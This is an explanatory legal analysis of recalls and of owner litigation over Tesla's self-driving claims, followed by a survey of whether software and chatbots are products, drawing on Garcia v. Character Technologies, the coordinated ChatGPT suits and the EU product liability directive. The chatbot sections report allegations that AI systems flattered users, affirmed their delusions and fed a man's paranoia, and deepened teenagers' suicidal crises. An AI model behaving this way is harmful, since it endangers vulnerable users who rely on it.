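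A recall also reaches people who would never sue. Owners of second-hand Teslas got the update whether or not they had heard of the defect, and it in effect covered the pedestrians around them too. NHTSA can later check whether a remedy worked, as it has with both companies, and can reject an unfinished one. Its letter on the flood recall required Waymo to file an amended report once it had a permanent fix (NHTSA, 2026). After awarding damages, a court does not check whether the defendant has changed the design.

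But recalls do not compensate injured people. The company chooses the remedy and can keep it mild, and a repair sent over the air to every car costs little. The speed of a recall depends heavily on the company's cooperation. Waymo took days or weeks to decide on most of its recalls, while Tesla, which disputed the agency's view, took 28 months from the opening of the investigation, and people kept crashing during that time.

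A state regulator, rather than the recall process, took Waymo off the freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred them from freeways in November 2026 after the repeated incursions, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company filed the recall two days after that.

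## What happened when buyers said self-driving software did not work as sold?

Most buyers of Tesla's self-driving software have never crashed while using it. They complain that the company charged them thousands of dollars for an ability their cars still lack. Because that loss is purely economic, they have had to rely on warranty and consumer protection law rather than product liability. Owners first sued in California in September 2022, and no court there has yet decided whether Tesla misled them.

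### The hardware claim

Tesla has sold its more advanced driver assistance features in two paid packages. Enhanced Autopilot can park the car and help it navigate highways. "Full Self-Driving", or FSD, also responds to traffic lights and stop signs and steers on city streets. Despite the name, the driver must supervise it at all times.

At a press conference on 19 October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said every car leaving the factory had the hardware for "Level 5" autonomy, the highest level on the industry's scale, at which a car needs no driver. Tesla's website also said its cars had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability". Musk said he felt good about demonstrating a drive from Los Angeles to New York, without anyone touching the controls, by the end of 2017. Judge Rita Lin described these statements in the Northern District of California's *In re Tesla Advanced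 Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025).

Thomas LoSavio says he read the hardware claim on the website and in a Tesla newsletter. In early 2017 he paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for FSD on a new Model S. Some later buyers paid as much as $15,000 for FSD, according to a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that other owners filed in June 2026.

Tesla has never made the coast-to-coast drive. It has twice upgraded the computers and cameras in its new cars, and Musk later conceded on an earnings call that Tesla would have to replace the older computers of people who had bought FSD. He said this would be "painful and difficult, but we'll get it done". The plaintiffs also produced evidence that Tesla had not applied to California for permission to deploy a car at Level 3 or above, where the system drives instead of the person. Tesla would need that permission before it could turn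 on the self-driving it had sold.

The hardware claim is more useful to the plaintiffs than the coast-to-coast forecast because it describes the car as it was on the day of sale. Musk may have sincerely believed the forecast, and a sincere forecast with reasonable grounds is not a misrepresentation just because it turns out wrong. The claim that the cars had sufficient cameras and computers was already true or false in 2016.

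### Arbitration and the lost warranty claims

LoSavio and four other owners sued separately, and the court combined their cases. They alleged breach of warranty, fraud, negligence and violations of California's consumer protection statutes. Four of them had ordered their cars through Tesla's website and accepted terms that sent disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Wiessner reports in *California Judge Rules Tesla Owners Must Arbitrate False Ad Claims* that in September 2023 Judge Haywood Gilliam rejected their argument that the arbitration agreements were unenforceable and sent their claims to arbitration.

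LoSavio had bought his car before Tesla introduced the clause. Judge Gilliam of the Northern District of California found that LoSavio had sued too late but let him revise his complaint (*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, 2023). In the same order, Gilliam denied the owners an interim injunction.

The arbitration clause kept far more people than those four out of court. It covers anyone who bought after 19 May 2017 and did not opt out, and few car buyers are likely to think of opting out. Andrew Kirtley, a lawyer for some of the owners, told Carrier Management (2023) that he was ready to file thousands of individual arbitrations. That could be expensive for Tesla, because companies usually pay most of the fees in consumer arbitration. But an award to one owner does not bind Tesla in the next owner's case, and the proceedings are private, so other buyers may never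 hear of the award.

LoSavio's revised complaint addressed the time limit by arguing that Tesla had kept him from realising he had a claim. Tesla's website said self-driving depended on "extensive software validation and regulatory approval", which could lead a buyer to blame regulators for the delay. LoSavio said he discovered the truth only in April 2022.

Judge Lin, who had taken over the case, ruled on the new complaint in May 2024. She allowed the fraud, negligence and consumer protection claims to continue, but only over Tesla's hardware and coast-to-coast statements. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face False Advertising Claims it Misled Buyers About Self-Driving* (2024) quotes some of the 2016 statements she found misleading enough for the case to proceed. By then, LoSavio was the only plaintiff left in court.

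The judge dismissed all of LoSavio's warranty claims. According to Daily Journal's *Tesla must face lawsuit over self-driving technology, judge rules* (2024), she held that he had not adequately shown that the cars were unfit. A car that carries people safely satisfies the implied warranty even if an expensive option on it never works. An express warranty fits the complaint better, since Tesla made a specific statement about the hardware. But LoSavio sued more than five years after buying the car, past the usual four-year limit, so he would have had to show that Tesla had warranted the car's future performance.

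### A web page as a product label

LoSavio's remaining claims could help other owners only if a judge certified the case as a class action. To do that, the judge must find that the class is large, that its members' claims raise common questions and that the named plaintiff can fairly represent them. In a suit for money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones.

In California false advertising cases, plaintiffs do not have to prove what each buyer was thinking, because the statutes ask whether a statement would mislead a reasonable consumer. A court can infer that every buyer relied on a company's important false statement, but only if the statement reached all or nearly all of them.

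A false claim on a food packet meets that condition because every buyer handles the packet. Very heavy advertising can meet it too. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the plaintiffs failed because Honda promoted a braking system in brochures and a limited run of television commercials, which many buyers could have missed.

Tesla does not run television or magazine advertisements, and it sells through its own website and sales centres rather than independent dealers. Judge Lin reasoned that this made the website more like a product label than an advertisement. The Autopilot page carried the hardware claim from October 2016 to August 2024, and it was the main place where Tesla explained what the packages did. She found it reasonable to infer that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on a package would have read that page first.

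Tesla replied with web traffic data showing that about 14,000 of the more than 11 million people who visited its site in December 2019, or roughly one in 800, viewed the Autopilot page. Judge Lin answered that most visitors to the site are not there to buy FSD, so the figure is weak evidence about the people who did buy it. The data also excluded visitors who used ad blockers, covered almost none of 2017 for the Autopilot page, and did not count visits to the Model S and Model X pages, which had at times carried the claim.

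It would have helped to compare the number of people who read the page in a month with the number who bought FSD that month. The public version of the order blacks out the number of buyers in the class. In *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, Tushnet questioned why the court had hidden that number and the prices Tesla had openly charged.

The coast-to-coast claim failed this test. Musk made it four times, but it never appeared on the website. Although he has more than 200 million followers on Twitter, his 2019 post about it drew roughly 2,300 engagements and his 2017 post roughly 300.

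Tesla also argued that the class members had different hardware, so a court would have to judge each version separately. The plaintiffs' expert testified that the sensors in every version struggled in bad weather, and Tesla offered no expert to rebut him on that point. The plaintiffs wanted a full refund of what class members had paid for FSD, arguing that the features delivered so far were worth nothing. Tesla disputes this, but Judge Lin held that one trial could settle the question for the whole class.

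On 18 August 2025 the judge certified two classes of Californian buyers who could seek money. One covered people who had paid for FSD before Tesla introduced the arbitration clause, and the other covered later buyers who had opted out of it. She excluded people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because Tesla had not marketed it as full self-driving. A third class, of buyers who might want FSD in future, could seek an injunction to stop Tesla from making the hardware claim until it was true.

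### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out all three classes on 16 October 2026. Judges Ronald Gould, Jay Bybee and Daniel Bress held that the case raised too many individual questions about what buyers had seen before buying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

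If someone bought FSD because a friend recommended it and never opened the Autopilot page, the hardware claim did not cause the purchase, so Tesla does not owe that buyer a refund over that claim. To separate such buyers from the rest, a court would have to ask thousands of people which web pages they had read, in some cases nearly ten years earlier, and Tesla could challenge each answer. The case would then become thousands of small trials, which class actions are meant to avoid.

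The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief Losavio v. Tesla Inc* (2026) argued that a class cannot include substantial numbers of people who never saw the statement. The plaintiffs' brief, described in Mealey's *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair 'Self-Driving' Claims* (2026), relied on inference, as Judge Lin had. Her inference is probably right about most buyers. But the plaintiffs had no survey showing how many FSD buyers had read the page, and their marketing expert had not conducted one. Neither side could establish that number from the traffic data.

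Tesla's unusual way of selling helped it in this ruling, because the owners could not show they had been exposed to a hardware claim that Tesla had put on a web page while leaving much of the publicity to its chief executive. They could have shown this easily if Tesla had printed the claim on every car's window sticker. AI developers also sell mainly through their own websites and their executives' public statements, so customers who want to sue them as a class could face the same problem.

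In August 2026 the same court had already reversed certification of a class of people who had bought eggs labelled "pasture raised". Kilpatrick's *Ninth Circuit reverses class certification in deceptive advertising litigation* explains that the trial judge had excluded the plaintiffs' expert on industry standards, which left them without common proof that the label was deceptive. The buyers had all been exposed to the claim because it was on the carton, but plaintiffs also need evidence that a claim misled people in the same way.

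The Ninth Circuit did not rule on whether Tesla's hardware claim was false, and LoSavio's individual case continues. He and his lawyers have asked the full court to reconsider and to clarify the standard for certifying deceptive advertising classes, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. If they fail, each buyer will have to decide whether to sue alone over a few thousand dollars. Judge Lin had found that class members would have little interest in suing alone because a suit would cost too much compared with the loss.

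### Owners' suits in other countries

Owners elsewhere have sued over the same software under different laws. The table includes the California case for comparison.

| Where | Who sued | What they seek or allege | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | LoSavio, for thousands of FSD buyers | Refunds for a false hardware claim | Class undone in October 2026, merits undecided |
| South Korea | 88 owners, in 2024 | Full refunds for FSD | Owners lost on 29 October 2026 |
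| Australia | A group of Model 3 and Model Y buyers and lessees, in February 2025 | Misleading claims about hardware and battery range; phantom braking | Evidence stage in mid-2026 |
| China | 10 owners | Refunds, plus three times the price of FSD or of the whole car | Suit filed |

The Seoul Central District Court is the only one of these courts to have decided whether Tesla kept its promise. It treated this as a contract question, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026). The owners said they had bought a car that would one day drive itself and that Tesla had failed to deliver it for more than eight years. The court found that the FSD option did not promise driving without human intervention, that Tesla's duty to supply further features depended on technical progress and regulatory approval, and that buyers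 knew some features could take considerable time.

The court also considered that owners had Autopilot and Enhanced Autopilot functions, and that a recent update had brought city driving and traffic-light recognition to cars with older computers. It ruled that Tesla was not responsible for delays caused by regulation in Korea or abroad.

Judge Lin had interpreted almost the same wording about regulatory approval differently. She reasoned that a buyer can believe both that the car already has the necessary hardware and that Tesla will activate the feature only after regulators agree, so the warning about approval did not cancel the hardware claim. Lin was deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action, while the Seoul court was deciding whether Tesla had broken a contract. Still, the comparison suggests that buyers are better off challenging a statement about what the car already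 has, because a seller can attach conditions to a promise of future software so that the delay is no longer a breach.

Australian law is more favourable to buyers when a seller makes a forecast. It treats a statement about the future as misleading if the business had no reasonable grounds for it, and the business must produce some evidence of those grounds. Seven or more people with related claims and a substantial common question can also start a class action there without certification, though the court can later stop it from continuing as a group case. Levine's *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025) reports that Tesla and the buyers suing it were still arguing in May 2026 over how quickly and completely Tesla was handing over documents, and that the court gave Tesla until the end of July to finish. Tesla denies misdescribing its cars and says that FSD needs an attentive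 driver.

The Chinese owners are demanding triple damages, which Chinese consumer law allows when a seller commits fraud. They will need to show that Tesla deceived them, not just that it was late.

### Phantom braking, frozen screens and remote repairs

Some software faults are more like ordinary car trouble. A car may brake sharply for an obstacle that isn't there, which drivers call phantom braking, or its touchscreen may freeze and disable the reversing camera. An owner with such a fault has to prove only that the car does not match its warranty, not which advertisement she read.

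An express warranty claim can be harder to win over software than over a gearbox. New-car warranties usually promise to repair defects in "materials or workmanship". In *Troup v. Toyota* (2013), a case about fuel tanks, the Ninth Circuit held that this promise does not cover design defects. Software that behaves badly in every car is running as its programmers wrote it, so a manufacturer can argue that the defect is in the design and the express warranty does not apply. The implied warranty covers design defects too, and a car that brakes for no reason is a strong example of one unfit for ordinary driving.

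Owners who sue as a class still have to show that the same evidence can prove the defect for all of them. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit partly reversed the certification of classes of Ford truck owners because the trial judge had not adequately examined that question, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Partially Reverses Certification of Classes Challenging Ford Trucks* (2026). The owners had complained of a violent steering shake in trucks from model years 2005 to 2019. A software defect should be easier to prove for a whole class, because thousands of cars run identical copies. But a company that updates its software every few weeks can argue that owners who complained in March and in June had different products.

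In an earlier case of this kind, Ford owners sued over a touchscreen system called MyFord Touch. Judge Lin cited it as one in which the plaintiffs could not prove that every buyer had seen Ford's advertising, because they had not shown how long the claims were on Ford's website or that buyers mainly went there for information. Ford settled the case in 2019 for about $17 million.

Tesla's arbitration clause can also take lemon-law claims out of court under general arbitration law. State judge Frank (2024) pointed out in *Tentative Ruling* that the clause is not the kind of dispute programme that exempts a manufacturer from one of the lemon law's civil penalties.

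Second-hand owners have weaker rights. Maximilian Bowman bought a used Tesla from an independent dealer after its first owner had taken it in for a speaker fault. The warranty ended shortly afterwards, before Bowman raised the problem with Tesla. He argued that the first owner's right to sue had passed to him with the car. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Bowman v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) because the right belongs to the first owner unless he deliberately transfers it. An owner who notices phantom braking and waits for a software fix can also lose a claim if the warranty runs out in the meantime.

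When an owner waits for a software update, it is unclear whether the update counts as a repair attempt. California's legislators were thinking of workshop visits, and under the state's model jury instruction a visit counts even if the mechanic does no work. So if an owner takes the car in and is told that a future update will solve the problem, that visit probably counts as one of the manufacturer's repair attempts.

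It is harder to decide whether a software update sent overnight to a car in the owner's garage counts as a repair attempt. The owner can argue that the manufacturer tried to fix the fault, and that it makes no difference to her whether the fix came from a mechanic or a server. The manufacturer can reply that it sent the update to the whole fleet, perhaps for other reasons, that it never had the chance to examine her car, and that the car spent no days out of service. The statute does not settle the question because the legislature did not write it with remote repairs in mind.

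The answer also affects the refund, because the deduction for use depends on the car's mileage at the first repair visit. Suppose the owner of a $40,000 car calls about phantom braking at 6,000 miles, waits through three updates and finally visits a service centre at 18,000 miles. The deduction is $40,000 × 18,000 ÷ 120,000, or $6,000. If she had gone in when she first called, it would have been $2,000. Under this rule, an early visit can increase the refund by thousands of dollars, even if the owner expects a remote update to fix the problem.

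### The licensing case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, including Tesla, so it could threaten to stop Tesla's sales there. In November 2023 it filed accusations that Tesla had misled the public since May 2021 with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV said the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published those words, and still could not.

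After hearing the case over five days in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect. The DMV wrote in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* that Tesla could take "simple steps" to resolve the matter.

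After the California DMV filed its accusations, Tesla changed the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so there would be no suspension.

The agency had an easier task than the owners. It had to show that the wording was misleading, but not who had read it or what they had lost. Because it was not a Tesla customer, no arbitration clause bound it. A month without sales in California, Tesla's largest American market, was also a more immediate threat than a refund judgment that might come years later, and Tesla could avoid it by changing the wording. LoSavio's third class had wanted a similar order against the hardware claim, but lost its chance to ask for one when the Ninth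 Circuit dissolved the class.

The difference in speed is smaller than it appears from these dates. The DMV's case numbers begin with 21, which suggests it opened its files in 2021, more than four years before Tesla dropped the name. The private suit may also have had an effect. Tesla removed the hardware claim from its Autopilot page in August 2024, three months after Judge Lin allowed the owners' claims over it to proceed and nine months after the DMV's accusations. No public evidence shows whether either prompted the change.

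In January 2026 Tesla also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and it stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000, offering it only at $99 a month, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Electrek noted that the switch coincided with the DMV's deadline and steered owners towards the paid product. Selling FSD only by subscription also reduces what a future customer could claim, because a subscriber would need almost seven years to pay $8,000 and can cancel if the promised features do not arrive. People who had already paid for FSD under its old name got no money from the DMV's case.

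## Does product liability law treat software and chatbots as products?

Toyota and Tesla could not argue that a car is not a product, and code that opens a throttle or turns a steering wheel is part of the car. A chatbot reaches people through a browser or phone, is not built into an object like a car, and produces words rather than motion. Chatbot companies have therefore argued that product liability does not apply to them. American courts have not settled the question, and the best-known ruling on it comes from one trial judge in a case that never reached trial. The European Union has settled it with legislation that gives member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt national rules treating software as a product.

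Whether software counts as a product matters because strict liability applies only to products. Someone hurt by something that isn't a product can usually sue for negligence, but she has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care and was careless. That takes evidence about what its staff knew and did. Strict liability can also apply to a company that only sold the product or made a defective part of it.

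### Objects, services and ideas

Some state laws define "product" in ways that seem to exclude software. Ohio's statute covers "any object, substance, mixture, or raw material that constitutes tangible personal property", and Tennessee's covers "any tangible object or goods produced". Courts often follow the legal summaries of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. In 1998 the institute used similar wording, but added that other things, such as electricity, can count when people distribute and use them much like tangible goods.

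Florida and California leave the definition of a product largely to judges, who can extend it case by case. This helps plaintiffs suing OpenAI, which is based in California. Judges in Ohio have less room to extend the definition. An injured person there could argue that a program exists physically, as data on a server, but the court would have to accept that a model running in a remote data centre is an object supplied to that person.

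Courts have also refused to apply strict liability to services. A surgeon, for example, must be careful but does not guarantee a good result. A chatbot resembles a service in that the customer pays by the month and the developer runs it on its own machines. But a surgeon treats one patient at a time, while a developer releases the same model to millions of people. One reason for strict liability is that a manufacturer can fix a design once for everybody and spread the cost of injuries over all its sales, and a chatbot developer can do the same.

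A long-standing and difficult objection to treating software and chatbots as products is that product liability law does not cover ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when picking wild mushrooms, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. It reasoned that the book's paper and binding were a product but its ideas were not, and it feared that liability without fault would discourage people from publishing. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like instruments. It added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be another exception.

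A chatbot resembles both the book and the chart. If someone asks it which mushrooms are safe, it answers in words, as an author would. But a machine assembles that answer on request, and the developer tested and adjusted the machine before selling access to it.

Since about 2022, several judges have looked at the feature that allegedly caused the harm instead of asking whether the whole app is a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, reviews the rulings below, except the October 2023 state court ruling in *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles County Superior Court).

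| Case | What the plaintiff blamed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Wilson v. Midway Games*, federal court, Connecticut, 2002 | A video game that allegedly inspired a player to stab her son | Not a product, because the harm came from the game's ideas |
| *Brookes v. Lyft*, state court, Florida, 2022 | The Lyft app, which allegedly distracted a driver who then hit the plaintiff | A product, because the complaint was about the app and not about any idea in it |
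| *Jacobs v. Meta*, state court, California, March 2023 | Facebook | More like a service, though its recommendation algorithms might be products |
| *Social Media Cases*, state court, California, October 2023 | Social media platforms | Not products, but negligence claims could continue |
| *Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, federal court, California, November 2023 | Particular functions of the same kind of platform | Alleged defects similar enough to those of tangible goods to support a product claim |

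The last two rulings came a month apart, in the same state and against largely the same companies, but reached opposite conclusions on whether software is a product.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and became deeply attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His schoolwork and mental health declined. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

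The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence had come in. At that stage a judge must assume everything in the complaint is true and decide whether it makes a valid claim. Florida's Supreme Court has no fixed definition of a product. When a new kind of case arises, it considers the purpose of strict liability and what other states have done, so Judge Conway did the same.

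The judge separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from her complaints about how the company had built the app. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report a problem or exclude indecent material, and had characters programmed to seem human, with stammering and a "typing" signal before each reply. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those design choices. In May 2025 she held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

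Judge Conway's test is easy to apply to a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what a character says. It is much harder to apply to a character's human mannerisms, such as a stammer, which is both a design choice and part of the text of a message. The most important design decisions about a language model concern how the developer trains it, and the results of training appear only in the model's words. If a chatbot agrees with a user's delusions because its training rewarded agreement, the complaint is about both design and expression, and the test does not settle which should prevail.

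Her precedents were also weak. She relied on a Florida trial court's ruling in the Lyft case and on a recommendation about the dating app Grindr that the court never adopted because the parties ended that case first.

The judge let Garcia pursue claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive business practices, but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She also kept Google in the case as a possible component maker. A parts supplier is liable if its part is defective and causes the harm, or if it takes a substantial role in fitting the part into a product and that makes the product defective.

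According to the complaint, Character.AI's founders first developed the underlying model at Google, and Google later supplied the specialised computing the app needed to run. Judge Conway held that only using technology Google had made public would not have been enough to support the claim against Google. A developer of a general-purpose model may be in Google's position when another business puts the model into its own app, and it is more exposed to liability the more it helps with the integration.

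In July 2025 the judge declined to let the companies appeal immediately, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and similar suits over young users, including two who died by suicide, so no appeal court will review the order.

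Lawyers have described the ruling differently. The law firm Morrison Foerster titled its account *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. Both descriptions are defensible, because the ruling shows that a chatbot can be a product if Garcia's allegations are true, and nobody ever tested them. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this one could give plaintiffs false hope, but he also thought such suits might overwhelm the AI industry.

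### Winning without the label

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about addictive features that had harmed a young user. The case came out of the same state proceeding in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products. Her ruling had allowed the negligence claims to proceed, and a negligence claim does not require a product. The plaintiff had to show that the companies were careless in designing and running their platforms.

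A chatbot plaintiff can take the same route, so a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would make the suits against OpenAI harder to win but would not end them. Under California's risk-utility test for products, a plaintiff who shows that the design caused her injury can shift the burden to the company, which must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. In an ordinary negligence case, she carries the burden of proof throughout.

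A negligence defendant can also deny that it owed any duty to the person harmed. OpenAI has done so in a suit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Judge Conway had rejected a no-duty argument in Garcia's case, holding that a company must take precautions when it releases something with a foreseeable risk that it can control. That reasoning is easier to apply to a user who kills himself than to one who kills strangers.

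SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a commentary on California's courts, argues that the state should now go further and treat platform features as products. It compares this to how California modernised consumer protection for manufactured goods in the last century.

### The suits against OpenAI

The main American case testing whether a chatbot is a product is *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, now in San Francisco. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their amended complaint pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so that the case can survive if a judge decides ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI has denied responsibility, arguing among other things that Adam broke its terms of use.

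Seven more suits followed in November, and their lawyers asked for one judge to handle all eight, which California allows when related cases are pending in several counties. Five of the eight were about deaths and three about psychological harm to people who survived. In four of the death cases, the families also alleged "negligence per se", which means using the breach of a statute as proof of carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that these families relied on California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and in one case on manslaughter too.

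The request to join the cases listed what the plaintiffs regard as defects:

- a memory that stores up intimate details about the user;
- mannerisms that imitate human empathy;
- heightened sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and affirm their feelings;
- a push to keep conversations going;
- availability at any hour, which can crowd out human company.

All five describe how the system behaves across conversations, and none depends on a particular sentence. The plaintiffs have a clear reason to draft them this way, since Judge Conway's test favours complaints about design. Engineers could change the memory and the constant availability without touching the model's words, but the empathy and the sycophancy are much harder to separate from what the model says.

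In San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve cases on 3 February 2026 as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported joining the cases, while the Raines opposed it. Murphy also froze the cases until a trial judge took over, which stopped OpenAI from challenging the complaints in the meantime and delayed any early ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

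One of the twelve shows why the label could matter to people who never used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly fed his paranoia. Adams's estate sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case because of the first, but he refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both estates plead strict liability for design and failure to warn, according to Courthouse News. A state judge and a federal judge may therefore each have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, and they may disagree, as state and federal judges did over social media.

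Other plaintiffs have tried to extend liability to violence against strangers. In April 2026, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not report her to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). The families call the failure to report negligent, and they say ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge her or direct her to help.

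*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private suits were filed in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect them to join the coordinated proceeding. In one, lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Most of the other complaints describe a crisis that the chatbot failed to recognise or made worse. The Habib complaint attributes the harm to the ideas themselves, so a judge who follows *Winter* would find it the hardest to accept as a product claim. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, mainly over its assurances of safety, a theory that does not require ChatGPT to be a product.

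No judge appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product. On 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Judge Conway's order of May 2025 remains the leading decision on a chatbot.

### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment protects speech from government interference, which includes court awards of damages for speech. Character Technologies argued that it could rely on its users' right to receive what the characters told them. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once successfully challenged a law on behalf of young men who could not buy from her. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it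 was at that stage.

The company had pointed to video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. The judge replied that the resemblance was not enough, because games are protected for communicating ideas through characters, plot and dialogue. She asked who expresses an idea when a language model strings words together. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI tool. On this reasoning, a chatbot's output may have no speaker to protect if no human chose the message.

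That reasoning can be challenged. The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, and someone who reads a chatbot's poem or its account of a war receives ideas whether or not a person composed them. Developers also deliberately choose what their models will and will not say, which looks like expression of their own. But a developer that relies on those choices comes close to admitting that it designed the behaviour the plaintiff complains about.

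Even if chatbot output is speech, a claim about a missing age check would probably survive, because requiring an age check does not punish any particular message. The speech defence and the product question therefore depend on much the same distinction between how a system works and what it outputs. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University made a similar argument against OpenAI, saying that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

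Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the other familiar defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. Social media companies have tried to extend this protection to claims about addictive design, and the California judge overseeing the state cases has rejected that argument more than once. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that she did so most recently in November 2025, when she sent three cases to trial. The plaintiffs in those cases argued that the companies' own features caused the harm, regardless of who wrote the posts.

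Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to protection under Section 230 because their own systems generate the text. The statute does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create, even in part. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text falls outside the law for that reason. A developer could argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote in the training data, or that the user's prompts supplied the harmful idea. Those arguments would fit a search engine that quotes a web page better than a chatbot that writes a new reply. Character Technologies did not make Section 230 one of its main defences against Garcia.

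### Europe's new rules

The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, defined products as movable things and electricity, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether that included software. Directive 2024/2853, adopted in October 2024, explicitly includes it. The preamble mentions AI systems and applies the rules whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud, so a chatbot sold by subscription is still covered. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects.

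The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. A substantially modified product counts as reaching the market again, even if the change came from an update or the system's continued learning. If a member state misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person cannot sue a private company on the directive alone. She has to ask a national court to interpret existing law as closely in line with the directive as that law's wording permits.

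Suppose that in 2027 a hiking app tells a user in Lyon that a poisonous mushroom is safe, and she falls seriously ill. A small French company sells the app, which runs on an American developer's model.

1. **Choosing whom to sue.** The French company is the manufacturer of the app, and the American developer is the manufacturer of a component. If the model was defective, both are liable and she can claim the whole sum from either. For a foreign manufacturer, the directive also makes the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU liable. Distributors and online marketplaces can be liable in some circumstances, for instance when a distributor fails to identify anyone further up the chain.
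2. **Getting evidence.** She has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
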